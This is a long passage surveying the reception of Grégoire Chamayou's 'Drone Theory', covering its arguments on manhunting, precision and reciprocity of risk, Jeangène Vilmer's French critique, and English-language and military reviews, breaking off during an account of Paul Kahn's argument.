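# Reception and criticism of Grégoire Chamayou's "Drone Theory"

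## What the book argues and whom it attacks

In *Théorie du drone* (2013), the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou argues against American killing by drone and against the philosophers who defend it. Chamayou, born in 1976, is a research scholar at the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique, France's public research body, in Paris. His earlier work dealt with experimental medicine and the history of manhunting. In *Cartographies of Capture*, Kieran Aarons (2013) sees violent capture as the theme that connects both subjects to Chamayou's work on drones.

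La Fabrique published the book in Paris. It has 363 pages, nearly fifty of them notes. Janet Lloyd's English translation came out in 2015 as *A Theory of the Drone* from the New Press in New York and as *Drone Theory* from Penguin in London. A Spanish version, *Teoría del dron*, followed in Buenos Aires in 2016.

Before any argument comes a transcript. On a night in February 2010 a drone crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada watches three vehicles in Afghanistan and disputes whether the shapes on the screen are rifles or children. Two helicopters then fire on the convoy, and afterwards the crew makes out women and children among the survivors. Five parts follow:

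- "Techniques and tactics" tells the history of the weapon and of the doctrine behind its use.
- "Ethos and psyche" deals with courage, suicide attacks and the supposed trauma of drone crews.
- "Necro-ethics" takes on the weapon's defenders.
- "Principles of the philosophy of the right to kill" asks what entitles a soldier to kill at all.
- "Political bodies" turns to the state's relation to its own subjects, which *The Drone Penal Colony* ranks among the most important effects of drone warfare for Chamayou. It includes a chapter on robots that decide for themselves.

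Chamayou calls the book "openly polemical", in a passage that Anna Hadfield quotes in her review, *A Theory of the Drone*, and says he wants to supply "discursive weapons" to opponents of drone policy. His method comes from the philosopher Simone Weil, who held in the 1930s that the worst way to study war was by the ends people pursue in it, and that one should look instead at the means and what they force on whoever uses them. Chamayou therefore begins by asking what the choice of this weapon does to its users, to its targets and to the relation between them, rather than whether a given strike had a good enough reason.

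### Drone killing under Obama

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries sensors and missiles but no people, and a crew flies it from a distance. The American Predator began in the 1990s as a spy plane. Over Kosovo in 1999 it only filmed targets and marked them with a laser for manned jets. A Predator first test-fired a missile in February 2001, according to a text in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the United States was using the armed version in Afghanistan by the end of that year. Weapons had been gaining range for centuries, but in Chamayou's account the drone adds a second distance, between the operator and the weapon, which can be thousands of kilometres.

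The practice became routine under Barack Obama. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* counts at least 563 strikes during his presidency, about ten times as many as under his predecessor. Chamayou gives an average of one CIA strike every four days in Pakistan, with which the United States was officially at peace, and cites estimates that strikes killed between 2,640 and 3,474 people there from 2004 to 2012.

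Many of these strikes were targeted killings, in which a state plans and carries out the killing of a selected person who is not in its custody. In *Theorizing the Drone*, an extract from the English edition, Chamayou (2015) recounts a *New York Times* report on how the targets were selected. Every week or so, more than a hundred security officials met by video link, reviewed suspects' biographies and recommended who should die next. The president then approved each name.

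A signature strike targets people whose identity is unknown because their behaviour fits a pattern that the attacker takes to mark militants. Analysts establish a "pattern of life" by recording where people go, whom they meet and whom they telephone, and layering these records on a map. A link to a suspect counts against a person, and a break in the daily routine may too. Chamayou believed that most drone strikes were signature strikes when he wrote.

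### From duel to manhunt

Chamayou had tried out this argument two years before the book, in *The manhunt doctrine*, an article for the journal *Radical Philosophy*. George W. Bush had said that the new war required America "to be on an international manhunt". Chamayou takes the phrase literally because American military writers had done so. A 2009 report from the Joint Special Operations University proposed making manhunting a foundation of national strategy. Chamayou contrasts this with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that war is fundamentally a duel. *How Drones Turned American Wars Into Manhunts and Humans Into Prey*, adapted from two of the book's chapters, gives another version of the argument.

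1. War in the classical sense has the structure of a duel. Both sides must confront each other to win, and each exposes itself to the other.
2. In a campaign of drone strikes only one side seeks contact. The other wins by not being found, and cannot reach the crew that is looking for it.
3. A relation in which one party pursues and the other can only hide or flee is a hunt.
4. Such a campaign is therefore a manhunt, whatever name the state gives it.

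The change of structure matters because it alters where and when a state may kill. A battle happens in a particular place, but a small zone of hostility moves with a hunted man, and if the hunter may strike wherever the man is, the whole world becomes a potential battlefield. Chamayou compares this with an old rule of English common law that let people chase badgers and foxes across another man's land because killing them benefited the public. He says the United States would like the same right over human prey in other countries.

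In a militarised manhunt, the state does not wait for an attack. Analysts look for the "nodes" of a hostile network, and the state removes them early because it estimates that they are dangerous, not because they have been shown to have done anything. Police officers may kill only in defence against a threat, and soldiers may use battlefield weapons only in an armed conflict. The manhunt borrows from policing and war but, in Chamayou's view, corresponds to neither.

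### Precision and the choice of target

Defenders of the drone often answer that it spares civilians. According to the text in the ICRC casebook, a drone can watch a place for a long time before anyone fires, and its near-live video can reduce the risk to civilians if its users strictly follow the law. John Brennan, Obama's counter-terrorism adviser and later head of the CIA, went further and suggested that no earlier weapon had let its users distinguish so well between a terrorist and an innocent civilian.

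Chamayou finds several confusions here, the main one being between precision and discrimination. He illustrates the difference with the guillotine, which separates head from body very precisely but does not help a court tell the guilty from the innocent. Precision is a weapon's capacity to hit what its user has selected. Whether the selected person is a legitimate target depends on evidence and judgement that come before the shot, so a more precise weapon does not by itself discriminate better between combatants and civilians.

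He also distinguishes hitting a target from hitting only that target. By the figures he uses, the Hellfire missile, which was built to destroy tanks, kills people within about 15 metres of the impact and wounds them within about 20, while a grenade has a lethal radius of 3 metres. He objects to comparing drones with the bombers of the Second World War and argues that they should be compared with whatever else could do the same job today. The alternative to using a drone to kill Osama bin Laden was sending a team of commandos, and nobody was proposing bombing the whole town as the Allies had bombed Dresden.

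Chamayou separately addresses a better version of the defenders' argument, which holds that the drone's camera, rather than the missile's accuracy, improves discrimination because people who see more clearly choose more carefully. He replies that a camera cannot show whether someone is a combatant. The enemy wears no uniform, and in a country like Yemen, where carrying a gun is normal, a gun proves little. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack a civilian only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. Where there are no troops on the ground, there is no fighting for him to take part in, so the drone removes the combat that would have shown who the combatants were. Chamayou compares it to a powerful microscope that, by operating, stops the phenomenon under study.

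Suspicion and probability take the place of visible fighting. On 17 March 2011 an American strike hit a group of men at Datta Khel in Pakistan. The justification given was that they had acted in a manner consistent with militants linked to al-Qaeda. Chamayou reports that they were holding a *jirga*, a traditional assembly, to settle a local dispute, and that estimates put the civilian dead at between 19 and 30. The official tally of civilian deaths could still stay low. Brennan said in June 2011 that there had been practically no collateral deaths in the past year. The *New York Times* later explained that the government counted every man of fighting age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death.

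### Killing without risk

If the intelligence were perfect, every person struck were an enemy fighter and a real war were going on, the guillotine comparison would no longer apply, but Chamayou's argument about risk still would.

It starts from the air war over Kosovo in 1999, when NATO ordered its pilots to stay above 15,000 feet, out of reach of anti-aircraft fire. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist and a leading figure in just war theory, asked whether a war without risk to those who wage it was permissible. Just war theory is the body of moral argument about when war may be fought and who may be killed in it. Walzer found nothing in that tradition against fighting from a safe distance, provided that soldiers could aim at military targets. But he also accepted Albert Camus's idea that one may not kill unless one is prepared to die. He concluded that commanders may protect their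 soldiers, but that NATO's leaders had no right to rule out in advance ever sending them into ground combat.

Chamayou thinks that Walzer bends Camus somewhat, but he wants the principle behind the worry. He opens his discussion with a remark by Joseph de Maistre, the conservative writer, that society lets only two people kill without crime, the soldier and the executioner, and that the two stand as far apart as possible. Something must keep them apart. The argument can be put this way:

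1. Killing a person is ordinarily a crime, and war lifts the prohibition for soldiers on both sides.
2. The ground for lifting it is reciprocity of risk, the condition that those who kill in war are themselves exposed to being killed. Each side grants the other the licence that it claims for itself.
3. A drone crew is out of reach of the people it kills.
4. The crew therefore exercises a soldier's licence without the condition that justified it, and what it does comes closer to execution than to combat.

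Chamayou recognizes that most weapons reduce the user's risk. He places the drone at the end of a scale on which death is certain for the suicide attacker, a risk for the ordinary soldier, and, in his word, "impossible" for the drone pilot. The trend toward lower risk is old, but he holds that its end point differs in kind, because a war that was merely asymmetrical has become unilateral.

Chamayou also makes a charge of cowardice and worries about how operating drones changes the operator. Hadfield explains that, for Chamayou, a soldier who is never targeted loses an occasion to reflect on violence, and with it the distinction between fighting and merely killing. Both are claims about character, whereas the four steps above concern whether killing by drone is permitted, so they would apply even to a brave pilot.

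### The case for the drone

Bradley Jay Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that drone operators are safe, in "Moral Predators", published in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2010. *Theory of the drone 11* quotes the main steps of his argument. It is part of the geographer Derek Gregory's chapter-by-chapter reading of Chamayou's book on the blog Geographical Imaginations. Strawser starts from a principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that it is wrong to order soldiers to take deadly risks that serve no greater good. Anyone who sends people to do something justified must protect them as far as possible, so long as the protection does not stop them from acting justly. Because drones give that protection, Strawser concludes that commanders are obliged, not merely permitted, to use them if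 doing so does not significantly reduce what their forces can achieve.

The duty has strict conditions. The action must already be just, and soldiers may not make themselves safer by putting non-combatants in more danger. If replacing a manned aircraft with a drone reduces at all the ability to respect distinction (attacking only combatants) or proportionality (keeping incidental harm in proportion to the military gain), the drone should not be used. Strawser accepted that whether drones meet this last condition depends on evidence, and he thought the evidence favoured them. He cited an Israeli account of how a missile's video picture grows clearer as it nears the target, and political scientist Avery Plaw's analysis of strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007.

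Strawser also sees no break in history where Chamayou sees one. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him describing drones as "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving the warrior away from his foe. If artillery and high-altitude bombers are permissible, drones cannot be wrong just because they are operated from a distance.

Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, of the Israeli military's College of National Defense, make a more radical claim in a 2005 article on the military ethics of fighting terror. They reject as immoral the usual view that soldiers accept danger so that civilians need not. A soldier is a "citizen in uniform", in Israel often a conscript, and the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him. They therefore rank the state's duties to minimise harm in this order: its own civilians, outsiders under its effective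 control who are not involved in terror, its own soldiers, and finally uninvolved outsiders in territory it does not control. They argue that the terrorists bear responsibility for the encounter, so a soldier need not accept extra danger to spare a bystander in territory the state does not control.

Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit answered them in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009, writing that an army should fight among foreign civilians with "the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". Kasher maintained his position in a later exchange with Plaw. He argued that a humanitarian outlook must extend to soldiers as human beings, and that drones avoid the difficulty of asking soldiers to die for enemy civilians.

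Chamayou distinguishes Strawser's position from Kasher and Yadlin's. Strawser puts the safety of non-combatants above that of soldiers. In Chamayou's reading, he can do so because he expects drones to make the choice unnecessary by saving "our" lives through their distance and "theirs" through their precision. Kasher and Yadlin do make the choice, and they make it by nationality. Chamayou accuses them of replacing the distinction between combatants and civilians with one between citizens and foreigners.

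### Why "necro-ethics"

Chamayou calls all of this work "necro-ethics", a doctrine of killing well, in contrast to classical ethics, which was a doctrine of living and dying well. Necro-ethics examines the procedures of homicide and certifies those it considers good, whereas he thinks military ethics should limit killing. When its practitioners say that the drone saves lives, he replies that it saves them from the attacker's own power to kill, which could have done worse. He also cites Hannah Arendt's warning that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil.

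The name also covers a way of writing. Terms like "collateral damage" and "humanitarian weapon" combine academic dryness with the language of administration, and Chamayou thinks they make the bodies hard to see. He makes the same complaint about some of the drone's critics, whose demands for exact figures and published procedures can produce the same columns of numbers. The chapter closes with Madiha Tahir's interview with Sadaullah Wazir, a teenager from North Waziristan, which Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 12* reproduces at length. Wazir lost both legs and an eye in a strike in September 2009. News reports said the strike had probably killed an al-Qaeda commander, but it had not. Tahir writes that people like Wazir ask for the killing to stop, not for transparency and accountability.

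## The dispute in France, from 2013

Chamayou argued his case in a series of interviews with the French press in May 2013. He told the newspaper *Libération* that some American and Israeli philosophers were working "hand in hand with the military" to justify targeted killing, and that someone urgently had to answer them. In the magazine *Regards* he called suicide attacks the weapon of the poor, who have only their bodies to fight with, and drones the weapon of the rich. France was then buying American Reaper drones without missiles, and he complained that nobody had protested, whereas a defence minister who proposed importing the CIA's torture techniques would have caused an uproar. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer later used several of these remarks against him in *An Ideology of the Drone* (2014).

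Some French-language readers adopted Chamayou's argument. A newspaper editorial on American strikes in Yemen, carried by Watching America, quoted his view that drones feed the threat they are supposed to remove. Robert Richard (2014), in *Tirez sur le drone*, a review for the Quebec journal *Liberté*, called the drone the coward's weapon and asked what separates war from assassination when only one side can die. The coffins that came home from Vietnam and the Persian Gulf had made Americans think hard before going to war, and Richard worried that they would think less hard once their crews stayed in Nevada.

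Marc-André Weber (2014), in *La guerre des irresponsables*, an essay for the film journal *Décadrages*, agrees with most of the book but gives a different account of what is wrong with drone warfare. In the republican tradition that he traces to ancient Greece, citizens who decide on a war bear its consequences, usually by fighting in it. Chamayou places the suicide bomber and the drone operator at opposite extremes, but Weber argues that both escape the consequences of killing, one by dying and the other by staying out of reach. He extends the charge to voters. Conscription exposed ordinary families to the Vietnam War, and they demanded its end. A professional army reduced that exposure and drones almost eliminate it, so citizens become spectators of wars fought in their name. This is a more serious complaint than cowardice because it does not depend on the pilot's character.

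Others had doubts from the start. Jean Birnbaum wrote in *Le Monde* in June 2013 that there was little philosophical debate over the choice of weapons in Iran, whose surveillance drones were helping Bashar al-Assad in Syria. In October the blog of the defence magazine *Défense et Sécurité Internationale* published a post on "myths" about armed drones in an interview Chamayou had given. A day later the blogger Abou Djaffar asked in a mocking title whether his readers also liked gladiator films.

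The fullest attack came in December 2013, when the website La Vie des idées published Jeangène Vilmer's *Idéologie du drone*, the French original of the 2014 review. He taught ethics and the law of war at Sciences Po in Paris and at Saint-Cyr, the French army's officer school. According to Derek Gregory's summary and reply, *Ideology of the drone* (Geographical Imaginations, 2013), Jeangène Vilmer also advised the foreign ministry on security. He cheerfully counted himself among the philosophers whom Chamayou accused of collaborating with soldiers, and objected that pointing to a person's employer does not refute his argument. He found the book stimulating, well written and at times brilliant, but thought that Chamayou wanted to make readers indignant more than to help them understand.

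### A weapon or a policy

Jeangène Vilmer's most basic complaint is that Chamayou wrote about one American policy, targeted killing, and called the result a theory of the drone. He compares this to calling a book on Russian cyberattacks *A Theory of the Computer*. States can also carry out targeted killings with aircraft, snipers, commandos or polonium, and they use drones mostly for other purposes, with surveillance flights far outnumbering strikes. In Libya, the crew of an unarmed French drone, the Harfang, spotted Gaddafi's men firing rockets into inhabited districts and traced their ammunition supply, and fighter jets then attacked.

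He treats signature strikes in the same way. He calls Chamayou's arguments against them "excellent" and adds cases of his own. In January 2010 the CIA attacked 17 men because it had watched them running and doing push-ups. Two months later it attacked a man who had twice met people in his car and had changed cars three times. He remarks that even a needle can be used imprecisely, and he blames these errors on the doctrine rather than the aircraft.

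The number of strikes supports him up to a point. Schu (2022), in *L'acceptabilité politique des drones*, counts only about ten American strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2007. Jeangène Vilmer gives figures of 122 for 2010 and 48 for 2012. The United States had armed drones throughout, so having them cannot by itself explain the changes. Gregory, though far more sympathetic to Chamayou, makes a related criticism in Geographical Imaginations. He notes that from 2009 to 2011 drones released only 5 or 6 per cent of the weapons that the US Air Force used in Afghanistan, while their cameras guided many of the rest.

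Jeangène Vilmer cites Walzer in support of his objection, but Walzer only partly agrees with him. Chamayou had drawn on Walzer's unease about riskless war over Kosovo. By 2013 Walzer accepted the targeted killing of people who plan terrorist attacks, organise them or recruit for them, and thought that drone strikes "could be justified under tough constraints". But he also warned that such a good technology tempts its users to relax the criteria for using it, and believed that the Americans had done so in Pakistan and Yemen. Jeangène Vilmer reads this as a complaint about excess, but it is also a claim about cause, since Walzer thinks that the quality of the weapon helps to loosen the policy. Schu similarly argues that Washington can use drones where its other weapons would be too politically sensitive, because drones put nobody on the ground. The objection therefore holds against the book's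 title and against any suggestion that every drone is an instrument of manhunting. It does not show that the choice of weapon has no effect on policy, which was the question Chamayou had taken from Simone Weil.

### Two senses of "humain"

The French word *humain* means both "human" and "humane". Chamayou asks how anyone can call a machine with no human being aboard the most *humain* way of taking life. Jeangène Vilmer replies that this argument shifts between the two senses. He points out that the lack of a driver doesn't make Line 14 of the Paris Métro crueller, that a surgeon may operate through a robot because it injures the patient less, and that human crews flew the bombers that burned Hamburg and Dresden. He adds that drones still depend on people, since about 160 on the ground keep an orbit of four Reapers going.

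He is right that the pun proves nothing, but Chamayou also argues that a device for destroying human lives cannot be humanitarian at all. Jeangène Vilmer answers that defenders of the drone claim only that it is more humanitarian than other weapons. The law of armed conflict relies on such comparisons when it bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and permits others, so anyone who accepts those bans must accept that some ways of killing are worse than others.

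He also rejects the guillotine comparison, because a drone, unlike a blade, collects information about its target. If a man buries a bomb in an Afghan road, the crew of an armed drone can see him do it and strike at once. This example suits his case unusually well, because someone planting a bomb is visibly taking part in hostilities. Chamayou's objection concerned people who were not visibly doing so, like the men doing push-ups, and watching them for longer would not have established who they were.

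### What would replace the drone?

Both men agree that the fair comparison is with whatever else could do the same job now. They disagree about what that is. Chamayou compares the drone's Hellfire missile with a hand grenade, as if soldiers on foot were the alternative. Jeangène Vilmer thinks that the United States would never have invaded Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and would instead have used Tomahawk cruise missiles or bombs such as the laser-guided GBU-12. He concludes from their radii that the drone's missile is much the most precise of the three. The figures do not all measure the same thing:

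| Weapon | Radius | What it measures | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grenade | 3 m | Killing | Chamayou |
| Hellfire | 15 m | Killing | Chamayou |
| Hellfire | 20 m | Wounding | Chamayou |
| Tomahawk | about 30 m | Killing | Jeangène Vilmer |
| GBU-12 | about 200 m | "Blast", not further defined | Jeangène Vilmer |
| GBU-12 | 200–300 feet (61–91 m) | Zone in which half the people die | Geographical Imaginations |

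Only the three killing radii are roughly comparable. By that measure, a Hellfire is deadly over an area a quarter the size of a Tomahawk's and 25 times the size of a grenade's. The figure of 200 metres for the GBU-12 looks doubtful because Gregory gives 200 to 300 feet, and someone may have confused feet with metres. If so, writing 200 metres instead of 200 feet made the area about eleven times larger.

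The comparison would fail even with better figures. Gregory points out in Geographical Imaginations that crewed jets and attack helicopters also fire Hellfires, and by his account a Reaper can carry GBU-12s. The radius depends on the munition, whichever aircraft releases it. The drone differs in that it can spend hours overhead before anyone fires. Gregory also doubts that drones had displaced the other methods. American ships had fired cruise missiles at Yemen, and special forces had operated on the ground in all three countries.

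Ground troops do not necessarily kill fewer civilians. Gregory cites an estimate by the journalist Gareth Porter that night raids in Afghanistan killed more than 1,500 civilians in ten months of 2010 and 2011. Chamayou also answers that perhaps nothing would replace the drone. The claim that drones kill fewer civilians than the alternatives assumes that the government would otherwise have used other weapons. Those weapons might have killed so many people that no president could have accepted the damage to his reputation. Jeangène Vilmer calls this argument optimistic and ignorant of history, and points out that NATO made 10,484 strikes in 78 days over Serbia in 1999. Schu's point about political sensitivity makes Chamayou's suggestion more plausible than Jeangène Vilmer allows.

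An example with invented numbers shows how drones could kill fewer bystanders per strike but more overall. Suppose that a government without drones would order 4 air raids a year, each killing 10 bystanders, for a total of 40. With drones each strike kills only 2, but strikes are cheap and endanger no pilot, so the government orders 30 a year and kills 60 bystanders. Drones would reduce the toll only if the government ordered fewer than 20 strikes. If it would not have used force at all without drones, all 60 deaths are additional.

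Jeangène Vilmer answers that last case by arguing that, without American drones, the Pakistani army would have done more of the fighting. Between the end of 2008 and the end of 2010, Pakistan's air force dropped 10,600 bombs on 4,600 targets in the north-western tribal areas. The army's 2009 offensive in the Swat valley killed nearly 2,000 people and displaced 3.4 million. If, in the invented example, the absence of drones led the local army to kill another 50 bystanders, the total would be 90 deaths with air raids and 50 with staying out. Drones, with 60 deaths, would then do less harm than air raids but still more than staying out.

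This is his most important argument, and its weak point is the word "more". The Pakistani bombing took place during the drone campaign, and 2010 was the busiest year in his own count of American strikes. The figures show how destructive the Pakistani operations were, but not that drones limited them. He repeated the argument in *Dire qu'on est en “guerre contre le terrorisme”, c'est un non-sens* (Libération, 2017), again citing 2009. The years after 2010 would be a better test, since American strikes fell by more than four-fifths, to 22 in 2014, but he gives no Pakistani figures to compare with that decline.

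### The missing militants and the other drone states

Jeangène Vilmer also accuses Chamayou of leaving out the people the drones were hunting. Amnesty International condemned American strikes in an October 2013 report but also described what armed groups in Pakistan did, including the double suicide bombing of a Peshawar church that killed 81 people. He compares Chamayou's method to describing a violent police raid at dawn without mentioning whom the police came to arrest. He argues that the hunting image makes the omission worse by casting the drone operator as the man who shot Bambi's mother. In his view, a state doesn't pick its target at random, as a hunter picks a deer, but for what it thinks he has done or may do.

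Gregory replies in Geographical Imaginations that there are "an awful lot of Bambis and their mothers" under the drones. Chamayou's image of the manhunt also does not require the target to be harmless, since it describes one side pursuing and the other hiding, and a murderer can hide as well as an innocent man can. The omission still damages the book, because nobody can judge whether a strike was proportionate without knowing what it was meant to prevent.

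Jeangène Vilmer was largely right about the spread of drones. He counted 87 countries with drones of some kind in 2013, about a dozen of them very interested in armed ones. China was selling the Wing Loong, which can carry weapons, for about a million dollars, between a twelfth and a thirtieth of the price of a Reaper. Pakistan, which appears in Chamayou's book only as a victim, had asked the United States for drones and turned to China when the Americans refused. In *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), Jeangène Vilmer counts 19 states operating armed drones, ten of which had struck beyond their borders, including Iran, Turkey, Pakistan and Azerbaijan. This spread makes it hard to keep calling the armed drone the weapon of rich postcolonial powers. The argument from reciprocity of risk holds up better, because it concerns the position of the crew and applies to a Turkish crew as much as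 to an American one.

### The French Reapers

By June 2015 France was flying unarmed Reapers from Niamey in Niger, and Jeangène Vilmer, in *Quand la France armera ses drones*, argued for giving them missiles. An unarmed drone can find a target but has to wait for a jet to strike it. French forces once identified a target's vehicle in open desert, but by the time a jet was free the vehicle had reached a town, where a strike would endanger far more people. This is a better argument for precision than the radii, because it depends on something the drone itself does.

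In the same article he restated his first objection as a diagnosis, blaming public resistance partly on a "syndrome Chamayou", the habit of confusing the armed drone with the CIA's use of it. He used the phrase again in his preface to *L'Âge du drone* (Entraygues, 2017), a collection written mostly by officers. When he signed the preface in November 2016, he was director of a strategic research institute at the École militaire in Paris.

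Jeangène Vilmer forecast that France would use armed drones discreetly and sparingly because it had only three Reapers, while Britain had ten and the US Air Force expected to have 346 in 2016. He advised limiting targeted killings to a very short list of named terrorist leaders who posed an imminent and demonstrable threat, in places where the local state could not or would not stop them. But he also wanted an exception under which the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, might sometimes kill outside any recognised armed conflict. The government could concede that such a killing was illegal while defending it as justified. His example was Ahmed Abdi Godane, the leader of al-Shabaab, whom an American missile killed in September 2014 with the help of French intelligence. He wrote that the DGSE would have used an armed drone from Djibouti if it had been able to. This is in tension with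 his insistence that a weapon does not bring a policy with it, since by his own account only the lack of a drone had kept a French service from carrying out a targeted killing.

France decided to arm its Reapers in 2017 and began strikes with them in December 2019. Its practice differed in some ways from the American one. Jeangène Vilmer, who interviewed French crews in 2020, reports that they worked in Niamey, four to a cockpit, alongside jet pilots and special forces, although France had successfully tested piloting from France in 2014. He gives no count of French strikes or of the people they killed, so his account supports the forecast of a distinct French model but not the forecast that France would use armed drones sparingly. The small number of drones was also a weak guarantee of restraint, as France had planned for twelve Reapers.

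A reason he gives for the delay in arming the drones is that some officers, mostly in the army, thought it illegitimate for drone pilots to kill because they did not risk their own lives. General François Lecointre, the chief of the defence staff, said that the sacrifice of one's own life makes the obligation to kill "morally bearable". This view, held at the top of the French military, is close to Chamayou's principle of reciprocity of risk. The military stationed crews in Niger partly as a concession to it.

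Jeangène Vilmer himself rejects the principle. He argues that armies have always tried to kill from a distance and that people have always called it cowardly, from the archers of the *Iliad* to the first submariners. A medieval knight, he says, could have written much of the book as *A Theory of the Bow*. He also denies that distance makes killing easy. The killers in Rwanda used machetes at arm's length, while a drone crew may watch a man for weeks and then have to count the bodies. He adds that drone warfare still carries risk, because 61 of the 210 people who keep four American Reapers in the air around the clock work near the zone of operations, where an enemy can attack bases such as the one at Niamey. The history does show that drones continue an older practice. But the danger at Niamey comes from whoever might shell the base, and the man the crew is watching cannot shoot back at them.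 Jeangène Vilmer accepts this, and replies that the same is true of artillerymen firing rockets from 70 kilometres away.

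## English-language reviews and the argument over killing without risk, from 2015

General magazines, philosophy journals and the periodicals of two air forces reviewed the book in Janet Lloyd's translation. Most reviewers accepted Chamayou's account of how American officials chose their targets, but they disagreed about whether it matters morally that a drone crew is safe.

In *Eyes in the sky*, his *New Statesman* review, David Patrikarakos (2015) admired Chamayou's writing for staying precise even though moral outrage shows on almost every page. He found the argument about the precision of drones most persuasive. He also stressed that drones may circle for days before they fire, while the people underneath live in dread. He doubted that any of this would change policy, because drone warfare kills too few Americans for Washington to give it up.

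Lisa Hajjar, who reviewed the book for Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, values its legal and political analysis. Combatant immunity protects soldiers who kill in war from a charge of murder, and Hajjar asks, with Chamayou, whether people who never enter combat can claim it. She agrees with him that a technology has replaced a strategy. Officials can count the militants they have killed but cannot say what victory would be. She adds that he offers no straightforward answer about what to do.

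Ziggy Schilpzand, in *Death and Sophistry*, a review for the philosophy journal *Krisis*, praised Chamayou for exposing the sophistry that presents drones as humanitarian, but complained that the book's twenty-three short chapters, each making a different point, keep interrupting the longer arguments, so important claims look weaker than they turn out to be on rereading. The argument about risk suffers in this way. Chamayou spreads it over chapters on courage, the right to kill and the state, and his critics tended to attack just one part of it.

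### The noble soldier

The New Inquiry's *Droning On* attacks the book from the left. The reviewer detests American drone warfare but thinks Chamayou promised a theory of the drone and delivered "a theory of the noble soldier". The reviewer argues that states have killed from a safe distance since the colonial massacres, and that drones have killed far fewer innocent people than the conventional attacks carried out alongside them. If Chamayou's complaint is that the killing is unsporting, the reviewer finds it late and misdirected, because it concerns soldiers' souls more than the people they kill. Chamayou dwells on a soldier who will not shoot a naked, defenceless enemy because of what he would become if he did. The reviewer answers with the example of Robert Bales, an American soldier who murdered Afghan civilians in 2012.

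Bales is a good counterexample to the idea that being near the enemy and in danger makes soldiers reflect on violence. The charge that Chamayou neglects the victims is weaker, since he devotes pages to Datta Khel and to Sadaullah Wazir. The reviewer and Chamayou both cite Madiha Tahir, who interviewed Wazir, to make much the same point.

The reviewer also accuses Chamayou of attacking drones only for faults that engineers could repair. Chamayou reports that in April 2011 American drones could not tell two Marines in full battle equipment from irregular fighters, and that people on the ground can exploit the delay in the video signal by zigzagging. The reviewer finds the zigzagging laughable, because nobody on foot could leave the missile's 15-metre lethal radius in a second, and adds that better cameras and more satellites might solve such problems.

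They would not solve the problem Chamayou thinks most serious, which is that no camera can pick out combatants where there is no combat. In the reviewer's own, similar theory, people appear on the screen only as possible threats, so better sensors detect more threats but reveal nothing about the politics of the people being watched.

In *Manic Pixie Drone War*, a review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Grayson Clary (2015) finds little to dispute in Chamayou's individual conclusions but thinks theory is the wrong tool. Officials had already distorted the meaning of words like "imminent" and "combatant", and Clary doubts more jargon will help. He also suspects the people who run drone campaigns rely on ethicists and legal memos much less than Chamayou imagines. Clary puts more faith in art, such as a series of tweets in which the novelist Teju Cole spliced famous works of literature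 with the language of drone strikes. Clary quotes Cole's version of Camus's *The Stranger*: "Mother died today. The program saves American lives."

Clary may be right about who makes the decisions, but his historical objection is more damaging. Chamayou often quotes earlier writers who seem to have foreseen the drone, and Clary takes this as evidence that reciprocity in war "is always being destroyed". If so, the drone is an ordinary weapon and Chamayou is mourning a reciprocity that never existed. Jeangène Vilmer made the same objection with his medieval knight and *A Theory of the Bow*.

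### Military readers

One might expect officers to dismiss a book written to arm the opponents of drone policy. Two who reviewed it did not.

Phil Reynolds, a US Army lieutenant colonel writing in the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, objects that every commander wants to kill from a distance. He thinks Chamayou gives too little weight to soldiers whose lives depend on drones. He also complains that the book repeatedly uses the air war over Kosovo as its model of riskless war without mentioning Serbia's ethnic cleansing there. Yet Reynolds counts the rejection of riskless war among the book's most important contributions, partly because an enemy who cannot fight back against overwhelming superiority turns to roadside bombs and suicide attacks.

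Harry Brierley, a flying officer who reviewed the book for the RAF's *Air and Space Power Review* in 2022, calls Chamayou naive about war, in which killing without being killed is a fundamental aim. He finds some of the evidence over-emotive, such as a comparison with a website that let users shoot live animals by remote control. But he accepts the guillotine comparison and the warning that tactically successful strikes can lead to endless war. An American drone had just killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, and Brierley sees no obvious strategic success in the strike. He recommends the book as essential reading for strategists and tacticians.

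Brierley also asks whether Chamayou would consider drone warfare ethical if the enemy used drones in the same way. On Chamayou's premises, the answer would depend on whether each side could strike the other's crews. If they could, reciprocity would return. Two crews who killed people in a third country from the safety of distant deserts would be no closer to combat. The question has since become a practical one in Ukraine, where both armies hunt soldiers with drones.

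Peter Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, finds Brierley's view of risk dominant in the armed forces. Olsthoorn, who teaches at the Netherlands Defence Academy, says that the people who still think of danger as part of a soldier's calling are mostly outside the military. General Lecointre is one exception. Chamayou describes others in a passage quoted in *The Drone Penal Colony*, saying that the most virulent early critics of drones were Air Force pilots defending their warrior values.

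Olsthoorn has a good argument against treating risk as valuable in itself. Walzer once held that soldiers must accept some danger to themselves to spare civilians. If a low-flying jet would endanger both its pilot and the villagers below more than a drone would, a commander who chose the jet would be putting the villagers at greater risk to prove his force's valour. Olsthoorn concludes that restraint in using violence is what defines soldiers. This refutes the idea that danger makes killing honourable, but leaves open whether danger is part of what permits soldiers to kill.

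### Kahn's paradox

Chamayou was not the first to argue that it is. The Yale law professor Paul Kahn (2002), in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, had done so eleven years earlier. Jeff McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, which opens a collection edited by Strawser, sets out Kahn's reasoning before rejecting it:

1. Soldiers do not choose their wars or, once they have their orders, whether to fight. They are therefore morally innocent.
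2. Killing innocent people needs a special justification. Kahn finds it in "a right to exercise self-defense within the conditions of mutual imposition of risk".
3. The aims of the war play no part in this justification. A soldier defends himself, and in doing so he happens to advance his side's cause.
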